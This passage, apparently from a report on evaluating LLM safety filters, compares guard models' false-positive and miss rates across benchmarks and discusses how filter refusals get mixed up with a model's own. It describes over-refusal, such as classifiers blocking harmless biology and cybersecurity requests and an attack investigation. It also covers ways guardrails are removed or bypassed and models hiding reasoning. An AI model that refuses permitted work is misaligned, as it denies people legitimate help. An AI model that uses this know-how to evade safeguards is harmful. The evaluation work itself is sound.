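The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes five steps for developers: state what their safeguards must prevent, list the safeguards, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. A developer that followed these steps would record much of what belongs under policy, filter version, miss rate and date. The post, which introduces a longer paper and a template, does not mention false positives.

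*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, recommends that developers document which safeguards they have implemented and summarise the evidence that those safeguards work. It also recommends describing tests of a model's capabilities in enough detail for others to repeat them, including the prompts and settings. Northgate's entries on threshold, sample and labelling would fit that advice well, though the draft does not apply it specifically to filters.

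The draft also acknowledges that filters can block legitimate work. Harmful and harmless cybersecurity requests often look alike, so developers may be unable to stop all misuse without blocking some benign uses. But the draft does not ask for a false-positive rate, results for subgroups of harmless users, or a description of how a block affects the user. It does tell developers to consider the costs and benefits of safeguards. Those costs could include wrong blocks, but the examples it gives are money, transparency, researcher access and privacy.

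General guidance on evaluation fills some of the gaps. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft about benchmark tests. The last of the draft's three stages is analysing and reporting results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). In announcing the report by Keller and colleagues, NIST warned that common ways of analysing benchmarks may fail to quantify uncertainty accurately, which supports publishing an interval. But general guidance does not always cover filters. A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes safeguard testing, explicitly including automated refusal tests.

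Guidance on misuse understandably concentrates on misses, since a wrongly blocked cleaning question does not help a criminal. For open-weight models, false positives can also weaken a safeguard, because an operator whose customers complain every day may raise the threshold or remove the filter, and the developer cannot prevent it. An operator could guard against this in the UK institute's first step by adding a limit on wrong blocks to its requirements. For example, the filter might have to block at least 85% of known harmful prompts and no more than 0.3% of harmless customer requests.

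## Measured false-positive rates of current guardrails

No guard model in the tables below would meet a 0.3% limit on wrong blocks. Guards that catch most harmful prompts wrongly block about 3% to 40% of harmless ones. LR-Guard alone wrongly blocks 4.0% on one test set and 40.1% on another. Much of the difference comes from how researchers choose and label their harmless prompts.

### How test sets choose harmless prompts

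XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 hand-written safe prompts that contain alarming words. For example, the safe prompt "How can I not bomb the test at school?" is about failing an exam. A filter that only searched for words such as "bomb" and "kill" would block many of the safe prompts, so XSTest is a good test of whether a guard uses context.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench* largely by having language models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still look suspicious, then having other models remove any that were really harmful. The benchmark has about 80,000 of these prompts in ten categories, plus 600 harmful prompts to identify models that answer everything. About 1,000 of the harmless prompts form a hard subset that even strong models often refuse, so a high false-positive rate on that subset partly reflects how its prompts were chosen.

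*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime with a harmless prompt on a related subject. The harmless prompts resemble questions that a chemist, a terrorism researcher or a fraud investigator might ask at work.

XSTest and the harmless half of FORTRESS contain quite different kinds of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A guard can recognize that a question about how to kill a computer process is harmless if it interprets "kill" correctly. Recognizing a fraud investigator's request as harmless requires distinguishing between two uses of the same knowledge, which may be impossible from the text alone. A guard could therefore do well on XSTest and badly on the harmless half of FORTRESS.

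None of the three samples ordinary traffic. For that, researchers use collections of real conversations, such as WildChat and ToxicChat.

### False positives and misses side by side

Young tested ten guard models in November 2025, mostly on prompts that were either clearly harmless or clearly harmful. Most of the harmless prompts were ordinary questions from the OpenAssistant collection, and most of the harmful ones were jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

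| Guard model | Harmless prompts wrongly blocked | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 8.8% | 18.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 8.2% | 22.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 12.0% | 22.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 35.9% | 42.4% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 34.3% | 50.1% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 5.7% | 55.1% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 10.2% | 55.2% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 4.1% | 67.8% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 2.7% | 78.2% |
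| LlamaGuard-7B (community version) | 0.6% | 95.5% |

Every guard that wrongly blocked fewer than 8% of the harmless prompts missed more than half of the harmful ones. The community version of LlamaGuard had by far the lowest false-positive rate, but it let almost everything through. LlamaGuard-3-1B did badly on both measures, so changing its threshold would not be enough to fix it.

The table's rates are 100% minus the accuracy that Young reports for each kind of prompt. Some of them differ from figures elsewhere in the same paper. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the error analysis gives a false-positive rate of 25.7% and a miss rate of only 12.5%. The accuracy figures may count a response without a usable verdict as an error, which could explain the difference. In a real service, the operator's software would determine whether such a response blocks the request or lets it through.

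The labels are debatable too. Young's "boundary cases" include "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?", a slight rewording of the cleaning question. The paper reports a miss rate of 87.8% for the ten boundary cases, which is only possible if nearly all of them count as requests to block. A guard that allowed this safety question was therefore probably marked wrong.

This also complicates Young's main finding, that guards did much worse on 145 newly written prompts than on public ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young plausibly suggests that the guard may have overfitted to public test sets or seen them in training. But some of the apparent misses may be disagreements about what a guard should block. For example, one of the new prompts asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information).

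In a larger comparison from August 2026, *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. They drew safe prompts from WildChat and unsafe ones from S-Eval, a test set of harmful requests disguised with ten attack strategies. Three language models labelled every prompt by majority vote, and people reviewed cases where no model in the majority had quoted verifiable evidence from the text.

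PolyGuard-8B had the best balance between the two kinds of error on prompts, with a false-positive rate of 9.11% and a miss rate of 9.58%. Blocking one harmless prompt in eleven would still be too high a rate for an ordinary chatbot. Wu and colleagues found that several other guardrails, including WildGuard and LlamaGuard-4, missed harmful prompts considerably more often than they blocked safe ones.

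The F1 scores make some guards look better than they are. Slightly over half of the prompts in the test were unsafe, so a filter that blocked everything would have had an F1 of roughly 70%. Five of the 18 guards scored below 67%.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well the guards judge answers. YuFeng-XGuard-8B did best, but it still flagged 14.76% of safe answers and missed 10.60% of unsafe ones. It also flagged 15.77% of safe reasoning traces, the text in which some models work through a problem before answering, and missed 13.65% of unsafe ones. An operator that filters both requests and answers can't assume the two filters have the same error rates.

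A false positive on an answer may also harm the user less than one on a request. Some of the safe answers in TRACE are refusals of harmful prompts, and the guard receives the prompt along with the answer. If it flags a refusal because the prompt was harmful, it blocks a message that would not have helped the user anyway. An operator would want to count these cases separately from useful answers that the guard blocked.

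Some false positives seem to come from applying a policy too broadly. In one TRACE example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a harmless question about investment products, classifying a general overview as unqualified financial advice. A bank could probably prevent this by rewriting the policy it gives the guard.

Artificial Analysis compared guards on 7,232 prompts from three public sets. It says it did the analysis independently, although NVIDIA was a partner. Its average F1 weights each set equally, so XSTest counts for a third of the score with only 6% of the prompts. This keeps ToxicChat, the largest set, from dominating, but the resulting mix of ordinary requests and prompts that only look harmful doesn't match any particular service's traffic. The comparison also shows recall and specificity for each set, and a consumer chatbot company would learn more from the ToxicChat results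 than from the average.

### The same guard on different tests

Young's table suggests that ShieldGemma-9B, a guard model from Google, rarely blocks harmless prompts. But Wu and colleagues report that ShieldGemma blocked safe prompts at a much higher rate than it missed unsafe ones. Given that gap and its F1 of 60.47% on prompts, it must have blocked more than 40% of the safe ones, around ten times the rate in Young's test.

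Differences in the prompts may explain part of this gap, but both teams took most of their harmless prompts from ordinary conversations. Differences in the instructions may matter more. ShieldGemma judges text against a guideline the operator supplies, and Artificial Analysis had to write its own for the comparison. When Young tried seven wordings of the instructions for the smaller ShieldGemma-2B, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one percentage point.

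Something also seems to have gone wrong with ShieldGemma in TRACE. On prompts disguised with codes such as Base64, the 2B and 9B versions have identical F1 scores for prompts, reasoning traces and answers, in both languages. Two different models are unlikely to produce that result unless they gave the same verdict on nearly every item. Neither published rate is a safe guide, so operators considering ShieldGemma should test it with the exact instructions they plan to use.

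Llama Guard 3 has a more stable false-positive rate. Meta's 2024 model card reported 4.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version on the company's own English test of answers, and later results are similar. The rate was 2.7% in Young's test. On XSTest, a published precision of 95.2% and recall of 80.0% imply that the guard wrongly blocked about 8 of the 250 safe prompts, or 3.2%.

Llama Guard 3's miss rates vary much more. It missed 20% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 78.2% of the harmful prompts in Young's test. XSTest's unsafe prompts are mostly direct requests, while Young's test included many jailbreaks.

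### What a low score on XSTest establishes

Arbiter is a guard model that writes out the strongest harmless interpretation of a prompt, then the strongest harmful one, and compares the two before giving a verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that Arbiter wrongly blocked 4.80% of XSTest's safe prompts and missed 3.00% of the unsafe ones, and concludes that it "does not show an over-refusal tendency".

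The result shows that Arbiter can usually recognise a harmless use of an alarming word. It missed only 6 of the 200 unsafe prompts, so it was not simply allowing everything. Llama Guard 3 had a lower false-positive rate on the same set but missed about 40 of the unsafe prompts, so Arbiter is the better guard on XSTest.

The 4.80% false-positive rate represents only 12 prompts out of 250. Its 95% interval runs from about 2.8% to 8.2%, even if the prompts are treated as independent. XSTest has also been public since 2023, so developers can tune their guards to this type of prompt.

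The same researchers later built LR-Guard, which learns from Arbiter but does its comparison without writing it out. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard's 4.0% false-positive rate on XSTest as an improvement over Arbiter's 4.80%. The difference is two harmless prompts, and LR-Guard missed three more unsafe ones than Arbiter did. Its speed is a better reason to prefer it. In batches of 50, LR-Guard took 61 milliseconds per prompt, while Arbiter took 664.

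Both papers also report results on other test sets. The table shows the versions of Arbiter and LR-Guard trained on WildGuardMix, a mixture of machine-written and human-written prompts. The researchers tested these same versions on XSTest.

| Test set | Arbiter: false positives | Arbiter: misses | LR-Guard: false positives | LR-Guard: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 4.80% | 3.00% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
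| ToxicChat | 5.19% | 12.15% | 5.34% | 9.39% |
| WildGuardMix | 6.18% | 13.66% | 6.08% | 13.40% |
| WildJailbreak | 7.62% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 3.30% |
| AEGIS2.0 | 38.45% | 7.84% | 40.11% | 5.95% |

Both guards wrongly blocked a slightly larger share of harmless prompts in ToxicChat than in XSTest, even though XSTest's harmless prompts resemble harmful ones and should be harder to classify than ordinary prompts. An operator therefore can't treat a guard's false-positive rate on XSTest as an upper limit on its rate in ordinary use. Some of the ToxicChat errors may come from a mismatch between its labels and the rules that the guards learned from WildGuardMix. Only about 56% of the ToxicChat prompts that Arbiter flagged were toxic, because toxic prompts are rare in that dataset.

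Arbiter wrongly blocked 38.45% of the harmless prompts in AEGIS2.0, a safety dataset from NVIDIA. Islam and colleagues also trained a version with the same method and underlying model on AEGIS2.0's own training data, and it wrongly blocked 13.48% of the harmless prompts in the same test. The original version had probably been trained on a different definition of "unsafe" or on too few prompts like those in AEGIS2.0.

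The better-matched version also missed more harmful prompts, 13.98% compared with 7.84%. A third version, trained on ToxicChat, had the lowest false-positive rate of the three on AEGIS2.0, 12.60%, but missed 26.06% of the harmful prompts. None of the three would suit a service that received mostly AEGIS2.0-style prompts and wanted to block fewer than one in ten harmless requests.

A guard can have high precision and still block many harmless prompts if the test contains few of them. In WildJailbreak, harmful prompts outnumber harmless ones by more than nine to one. AprielGuard, another recent guard, had 97% precision on this test, compared with Arbiter's 99%, and both caught about 96% of the harmful prompts. But AprielGuard wrongly blocked 31% of the harmless prompts, about four times as many as Arbiter.

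Arbiter's XSTest score is therefore good evidence about one kind of mistake, which is blocking harmless requests because they contain alarming words. Children often use such words innocently, so the homework company could use the score to decide that Arbiter is worth testing on its own pupils' questions.

### Anthropic's tests on real traffic

Few developers have published false-positive rates from their own traffic, but Anthropic has done so for two generations of filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation. The researchers wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and prohibited kinds of content, had a language model generate examples from it, and trained an input filter and an output filter on those examples.

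The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.ai. This increase, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant. In a separate test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

The later system by Cunningham and colleagues, which runs two classifiers in sequence, refused 0.05% of production traffic, or one request in 2,000. If nearly all of that traffic was harmless, the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%, and presumably lower, since some of the refusals would have been correct.

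PolyGuard-8B blocked 9.11% of the safe prompts in TRACE, around 180 times the false-positive rate of Anthropic's filters. The two rates aren't directly comparable, for several reasons.

The filters cover different subjects. Anthropic built its classifiers mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and very few people ask a chatbot about anything close to those subjects. TRACE covers nine broad categories of risk, including hate speech, privacy and bad financial or medical advice, which often come up in ordinary conversations. PolyGuard-8B therefore has many more chances to wrongly flag the same WildChat prompt, and its false-positive rate would probably fall a great deal if an operator restricted it to nuclear weapons.

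The thresholds also differ. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs using WildChat, the collection from which TRACE took its safe prompts. A low false-positive rate on similar conversations therefore reflects their design choice, and the more informative measure is how many harmful requests the guardrail missed as a result. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, ran PolyGuard-8B as supplied.

Even Anthropic's two figures measure slightly different things. The 0.38 points are the change in how often the whole system refused, counted over conversations, so they exclude filter blocks on requests Claude would have declined anyway. The 0.05% is the share of traffic that the later filters refused. Part of the apparent fall could come from this change of unit, although the later system may well be much more precise.

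Anthropic's numbers are still useful because they show that a filter with a narrow purpose can run on a large chatbot with very few interruptions. A hosting service that put a similar filter in front of an open-weight model might achieve a similar rate if its customers resembled Claude.ai's users, but probably not if they were mostly biology laboratories.

### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

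An average over millions of requests can also hide a block that matters a lot. In 2026, Hugging Face was investigating an attack on its systems when the safeguards on closed models blocked its defensive analysis. The company switched to open-weight models.

To find out what an attacker did, an investigator may have to show a model the attacker's commands or code and ask what they do. An attacker who wanted to improve the same code might send nearly the same request. The filter processes the text but usually can't reliably determine who sent it or why, so the investigator's harmless request is unusually hard to distinguish from a harmful one.

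The incident shows that a false positive can have serious consequences. Someone whose question about cleaning products gets blocked can reword it or use a search engine, but a company under attack may lose hours while the attacker still has access. The company can't always remove the suspicious material from its request, because it needs the model to examine that material.

It also shows an advantage of being the operator, who doesn't have to ask a provider for an exception. But Hugging Face is unusually well prepared to run its own models because hosting open-weight models is part of its business. The furniture shop probably wouldn't have the hardware or staff to switch models during an attack.

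Nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from this incident without knowing how many harmless requests Hugging Face and other defenders sent and how many of those the safeguards blocked. Collecting similar accounts would not supply these numbers, because people more readily report investigations that a filter disrupted than those it didn't.

The incident could have happened even if the filter's average false-positive rate was very low. Suppose that one request in 100,000 comes from someone investigating an attack. Blocking all of these requests would add only 0.001 percentage points to the overall rate. A provider could truthfully report a rate of 0.05% and still be useless to investigators. To detect the problem, it would have to test a sample of real investigation requests separately, as Northgate does for its Spanish-speaking customers.

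The incident doesn't show that the provider should have raised its threshold for everyone, because a filter that allowed any request containing attack code would also help attackers who claimed to be investigating. Verifying the account is likely to work better because it gives the provider information that isn't in the request. But a company would need to complete checks such as Anthropic's before an attack, when it may not see any reason to apply.

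## Telling the filter's refusals from the model's own

When a chatbot refuses an investigator's harmless request, the refusal may come from a filter or from the model itself. Raising the filter's threshold would not change the model's own refusals. Those are the only refusals that come with downloaded weights.

Published results often combine the filter's refusals with the model's own. *CyberDualEval* (2026), which tests how models handle cybersecurity requests, calculates a score by adding the rate of correct answers to the rate of correct refusals and subtracting 1. It says the score describes "a model, or its provider guardrail". That is reasonable for a customer, who gets both together. But as with Mistral's 96.6% for Large 4, nobody could tell from such a score alone how a downloaded model would do without the provider's guardrail.

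### Guard share and marginal effect

Suppose Northgate Hosting, the invented company from earlier, sends 100 harmful requests through its service. The input filter blocks 60, and the model receives the other 40 and refuses 30. The filter made 60 of the service's 90 refusals, so the guard share is 67%.

Without the filter, the service might refuse more than 30 requests, because the model would also receive the 60 that the filter blocked and might refuse many of them. Suppose Northgate sends all 100 requests straight to the model, which refuses 80. Adding the filter then raises the refusal rate from 80% to 90%, and this change of only 10 percentage points is the filter's marginal effect.

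The model refuses 30 of the 40 requests that the filter allows, so it must also refuse 50 of the 60 that the filter blocks. The guard share assigns all 50 to the filter because the filter acts first. If Northgate checked answers instead of requests, and the check stopped the same 10 harmful answers that the model would otherwise have given, the guard share would be 11%, even though the service would still refuse 90 requests.

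| What is running | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Filter and refusal training | 90 |
| Refusal training only | 80 |
| Filter only | 60 |
| Neither | 0 |

The last two rows assume that the model answers everything once its refusal training is removed. The second row covers an operator who deletes the filter. The third covers a customer who fine-tunes the refusals away on a hosted service while the host keeps its filter running. The fourth covers someone with a private copy, who can remove both.

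Refusal training produced only a third of the full system's refusals, but removing it would lower the refusal rate by 30 points, three times as much as removing the filter would. Northgate could not have learned this from the guard share, because with the same 60 blocks and 30 model refusals, the model alone might refuse anywhere from 30 to 90 requests. The filter's marginal effect could therefore range from 60 points to zero.

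### One guard, three guard shares

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the filter's refusals from the model's own. They placed the text guard WildGuard in front of two open-weight models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, and used 100 harmful prompts for each test. When WildGuard blocked a prompt, the software returned a fixed refusal message without querying the model, so the researchers could count blocks by looking for that exact message. They used another language model to judge which of the remaining responses were refusals.

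| What WildGuard read | Blocks | Model refusals | Guard share | Possible in a real service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful content | 0 | All refusals | 0% | Yes |
| The harmful content in disguised form | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | Yes |
| The original request, supplied by the tester | 98 | About 1 | 99% | No |

In the first setting, the harmful content was in a part of the input that WildGuard doesn't read. In the second, WildGuard read what an attacker would send. In the third, the researchers gave WildGuard the undisguised request while the model still received the disguised one. A deployed filter doesn't have this advantage, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also send the original.

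A tester could create the third setting by accident. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used benchmark stores the original request beside the version the attacker sends, without marking which is which. They also examined the code of four other projects and found no published result from them that this mistake had inflated, so the error is not known to be widespread.

Supplying a guard with the original request would make it look far more useful than it is. WildGuard reduced harmful answers by 38 to 59 percentage points when it had the original request. When it read only the disguised version, the reduction was 9 to 20 points, and the smallest of the four reductions was not statistically significant. ECSO, a defence that has the model check its own answer and write a new one if necessary, reduced harmful answers by 8 to 38 points with the original request and had no significant effect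 without it.

The researchers decided to calculate guard shares only after collecting the first results, which would normally be a reason for caution. They then registered their predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations of model and test condition, and the predictions held. Repeating the main tests gave nearly the same counts. The exact percentages come from one guard and two fairly small models, so an operator should not expect the same figures elsewhere.

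### The same share with very different effects

The study also gives a real example of the difference between guard share and marginal effect. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests when they were in plain words it could read, so its guard share was 100% with both models. It reduced the number of harmful answers from 5 to 0 with InternVL3 and from 45 to 0 with Pixtral.

Without any guard, InternVL3 refused 96 of these requests and Pixtral refused 14. Removing WildGuard would therefore take away little of the protection on these prompts for InternVL3, but almost all of it for Pixtral. A report that gave only the guard share, or only the number of harmful answers, which was zero for both systems, would not show this difference.

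A system can also have a high refusal rate when its guard blocks nothing. In another test with InternVL3, the harmful content was in the part of the input that WildGuard doesn't read. The system refused 91 of 100 requests, and all 91 refusals came from the model. With GuardReasoner-VL, which does read that part, the system refused all 100, and 99 of the refusals came from the guard. When WildGuard missed the same part of the input with Pixtral, which seldom refused by itself, the system gave 59 harmful answers, compared with 60 without a guard.

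A response that counts as a refusal can still be harmful. In one test of disguised requests on InternVL3, 62 of 100 responses counted as refusals and 48 as harmful. Thirteen counted as both because the model refused and then partly answered anyway. Evaluators measuring what harm a filter prevents therefore have to count harmful answers as well as refusals.

### What the guards did to harmless requests

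Zhang and colleagues ran three guards on 200 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that look suspicious. They took 100 from its hard subset and describe the other 100 as ordinary.

| Guard, on text it could read | Harmful prompts blocked | Hard harmless prompts blocked | "Ordinary" harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 of 100 | 76 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
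| Llama Guard 3 | 81 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

WildGuard caught every harmful prompt but also blocked 13% of the harmless ones, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 21%. The rate on a real service could well be lower, because these harmless prompts are meant to look suspicious, and the researchers do not offer the results as general rates. Llama Guard 3 might suit a service that can tolerate missing more harmful prompts.

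WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 blocked no prompts, harmless or harmful, when the content was in the part of the input they don't read.

A defence can produce the opposite result by refusing nearly everything. In a separate comparison on Google's Gemini models, the configuration with the fewest harmful answers refused 74% to 100% of the harmless prompts. Some of these refusals came from the models themselves, which is another reason to run harmless requests with and without the defence.

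### Testing the model, the filter and both

Northgate could tell the filter's refusals from the model's by running the same harmful and harmless requests in three configurations. All the counts are invented, and those in the first column of numbers continue the example above.

| Configuration | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Who needs the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80 of 100 | 30 of 1,000 | People who download the weights |
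| Filter alone | 60 of 100 | 10 of 1,000 | Operators who want to use the filter with another model |
| Both together | 90 of 100 | 38 of 1,000 | Northgate's customers |

The filter adds 10 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmful requests and 0.8 points on harmless ones. If Northgate removed the filter because customers complained about wrong refusals, these would fall only from 38 to 30 per 1,000 harmless requests, because most of them come from the model.

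To test the model alone, Northgate has to switch off every filter and record the system prompt, since a hidden instruction to be cautious could change the model's answers. To test the input filter alone, it can record the filter's decisions without sending the requests to a model. An output filter checks answers, so Northgate would test it on a fixed set of harmful and harmless answers. In each filter test, the filter should receive exactly what it would receive in customer use.

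Northgate can't calculate the third result from the other two because it depends on how much the filter's refusals overlap with the model's, just as it would with a pair of filters. The filter and the model can also affect each other. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that guards that read answers tend to treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety.

Once the service is running, its logs can show whether each refusal came from the filter or the model. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that records each filter decision with the policy version and the final outcome. It also warns that rates of allowed and blocked requests are not error rates. If the filter's share of refusals doubled, Northgate would know that something had changed, but reviewers would still have to read a sample of the blocked requests to learn whether the extra blocks were correct.

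Outside testers have a harder job because they may not be able to switch off a provider's filter or even know it exists. When Zhang and colleagues sent one kind of disguised request to Claude Sonnet 4.6, they got empty responses to 82–93% of the prompts, whether or not they added a defence of their own. They attributed this to a filter on Anthropic's API and excluded those results from part of their analysis. Their scoring method counts empty responses as refusals, so a less careful reader could have concluded that the model itself was almost impossible to misuse.

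Even tests of open-weight models can mistake a filter's refusals for the model's own. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a later benchmark in the FORTRESS family, ran several Korean models on the researchers' own processors but used commercial services for the others, including open-weight models such as Llama 4. If one of those services ran a filter, its blocks would count as the model's refusals.

Providers can help by turning filters off for a test. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI calls this common practice for tests of dangerous capabilities. It would be just as useful for tests of wrong refusals, though the results would not reflect the model alone if only some safeguards were relaxed.

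### Claude Fable 5's 55.1% on Inkling's model card

Thinking Machines Lab published a comparison on Inkling's model card that shows why these details matter. It includes two scores from FORTRESS, the test set that pairs adversarial prompts with harmless ones on related subjects:

| Model | FORTRESS Benign | FORTRESS Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 95.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 82.4% |
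| Claude Fable 5 | 55.1% | 96.0% |

The card does not define either score. Scale AI, which owns the benchmark, defines its own measures on its results page, *Fortress*. The over-refusal score, where lower is better, is the percentage of harmless prompts that a model refuses, as judged by a separate model.

Thinking Machines Lab's "Benign" figure is almost certainly 100% minus that score. Otherwise Inkling would have refused 95.9% of the harmless prompts, and every other model in the comparison except Fable 5 would have refused at least 90%. Inkling therefore seems to have refused 4.1% and Fable 5 44.9%. (Neither is a whole number of refusals out of 500 prompts, so the company may have averaged several runs or used a different number of prompts.)

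The adversarial score measures how harmful the responses are, not how often requests are refused. Scale AI has a panel of models answer four to seven yes-or-no questions about the harmful content of each response, and averages the results into a risk score. If Thinking Machines Lab again subtracted from 100% to get the score it reported, Inkling's average risk score was 22.0. A few very harmful answers or many slightly harmful ones could produce that average, so nobody can calculate the guard's share of refusals from it.

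Fable 5's refusal rate on harmless prompts is unusually high. The highest over-refusal score in Scale AI's published ranking is 21.07%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the scores for Claude 4 models range from 1.89% to 5.24%. Either Anthropic trained Fable 5 to refuse much more often than those models, or something outside the model was blocking the prompts.

Anthropic's documents make the second explanation plausible. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released the model with separate classifiers deliberately set to block many harmless cybersecurity requests. It had also trained the model to decline dangerous requests, so a refusal could come from either the classifiers or the model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds that at launch the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions, a subject FORTRESS covers.

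The dates are also consistent with this explanation. Thinking Machines Lab dates the comparison scores to 14 July 2026 in the Hugging Face copy of the card. Fable 5 had returned to general use after a suspension on 1 July, with a new classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic did not relax the biology classifier until 7 August, when it reported that the change cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its own tests.

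Customers who used Fable 5 on 14 July were therefore using it with these classifiers. Thinking Machines Lab probably used ordinary customer access, which would mean the classifiers were on during its test. This is a guess, because the lab does not say how it accessed the model and Anthropic's documents don't discuss the test.

Even if the classifiers were on, readers can't tell how many of the refusals they produced. The card gives only the overall score on FORTRESS, which also covers terrorism, fraud and other crime, while the two Anthropic announcements are about cybersecurity and biology. A breakdown by subject would help, because a cluster of refusals in biology would suggest that the classifiers produced them.

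In July, when a classifier blocked a request, Anthropic's service sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If this happened during the test, Opus 4.8 may have answered some of the harmless prompts, and the refusal checker would have counted them as answered. The 44.9% would then leave out those blocks, and part of Fable 5's score would reflect Opus 4.8's answers. Neither problem would arise if the test software recorded each block as a refusal.

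Anthropic reports in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the model very rarely refused harmless prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. This is some evidence that the model is not generally reluctant to answer. But FORTRESS covers other subjects, on which the model might refuse far more often.

The 55.1% therefore measures whatever service Thinking Machines Lab reached on one day. It doesn't show how often the underlying model refuses harmless requests, what the guard share was, or how many refusals would disappear without the classifiers. The 96.0% on adversarial prompts has the same problem, since the classifiers may have stopped answers that the model would have given. The scores may also not apply to later versions. Anthropic reports fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than Fable 5 had at launch, although Fable 5.1's classifiers are still more likely to trigger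 than those on Opus 5.

Anthropic could answer most of these questions by running the FORTRESS prompts on Fable 5 with its classifiers on and then off, and recording each block. One of Anthropic's trusted partners could get part of the answer by running the same prompts on Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. If Mythos 5 refused only 5% of the harmless prompts, for example, the extra safeguards on Fable 5 would be the likely cause of most of Fable 5's refusals.

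Inkling's 95.9% and Fable 5's 55.1% may not be directly comparable. The card mentions no filter around Inkling, so Inkling's score probably measures the weights alone, while Fable 5's probably measures a full service. Putting a guard model in front of Inkling, as the card advises, would probably raise its adversarial score and lower its benign one. A company choosing between the two models should compare Fable 5 with the guarded version of Inkling, using harmless requests from its own customers.

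## How model cards can separate the two kinds of safety claim

Anyone comparing Inkling with Fable 5 has to guess which safeguards were on when each model was tested. The gpt-oss card is clearer. OpenAI calls it a model card rather than a system card and states that, unless otherwise noted, the results describe the "default performance" of the two gpt-oss models. Readers can therefore tell, without knowing how OpenAI usually runs its tests, that most of the card's safety figures are weight-level claims.

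The card reports on the released models and on tampered copies in separate chapters. On OpenAI's older set of prohibited requests, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers at least 96.7% of the time in every category. OpenAI considers this set too easy to measure further progress. On a newer set of many-turn exchanges that are more like real conversations, its results ranged from 69.2% for non-violent wrongdoing to 96.7% for sexual content involving minors. Both sets of figures describe the same weights, so readers need to know how hard each test was, even when the figures are correctly labeled.

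The chapter on tampered copies covers only biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI made no such copy for the third category it tracks, AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to do AI research. Its conclusion that gpt-oss-120b is below High in that category is therefore based only on the released model. OpenAI discloses this, and also discloses that in one biology comparison its own models could browse the web but the three competing open-weight models could not.

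Operators can choose between three levels of reasoning, but the safety tables for the released models do not show which level OpenAI used. The card also has no refusal rate for harmless requests. OpenAI counted every answer that was not unsafe as a success, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

### What OpenAI tells deployers to add

OpenAI's general warning about extra safeguards comes with some more specific advice. The company deliberately put no pressure on the models' written reasoning during training, because a model trained to avoid "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. The reasoning may therefore contain material that breaks OpenAI's policies, and developers should filter, moderate or summarise it before users see it. If the homework company displayed the raw reasoning to pupils, its product could be unsafe even if every final answer was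 harmless. (The unfiltered reasoning also has a use, since an operator can monitor it for signs of misbehaviour.)

A host may let its customers write a developer message that accompanies every request, and a customer could use that message to get around the model's guardrails. The host's system message may not prevent this, because gpt-oss does not always prioritize system messages over developer messages. OpenAI suggests that developers can fine-tune the models to resist the jailbreaks they encounter, but the developers would then have to repeat the model card's safety tests.

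OpenAI gives no measured results for any of this advice and makes no claim about how gpt-oss performs behind a filter. But readers can easily tell the card's results from its advice.

### Inkling and its untested filter

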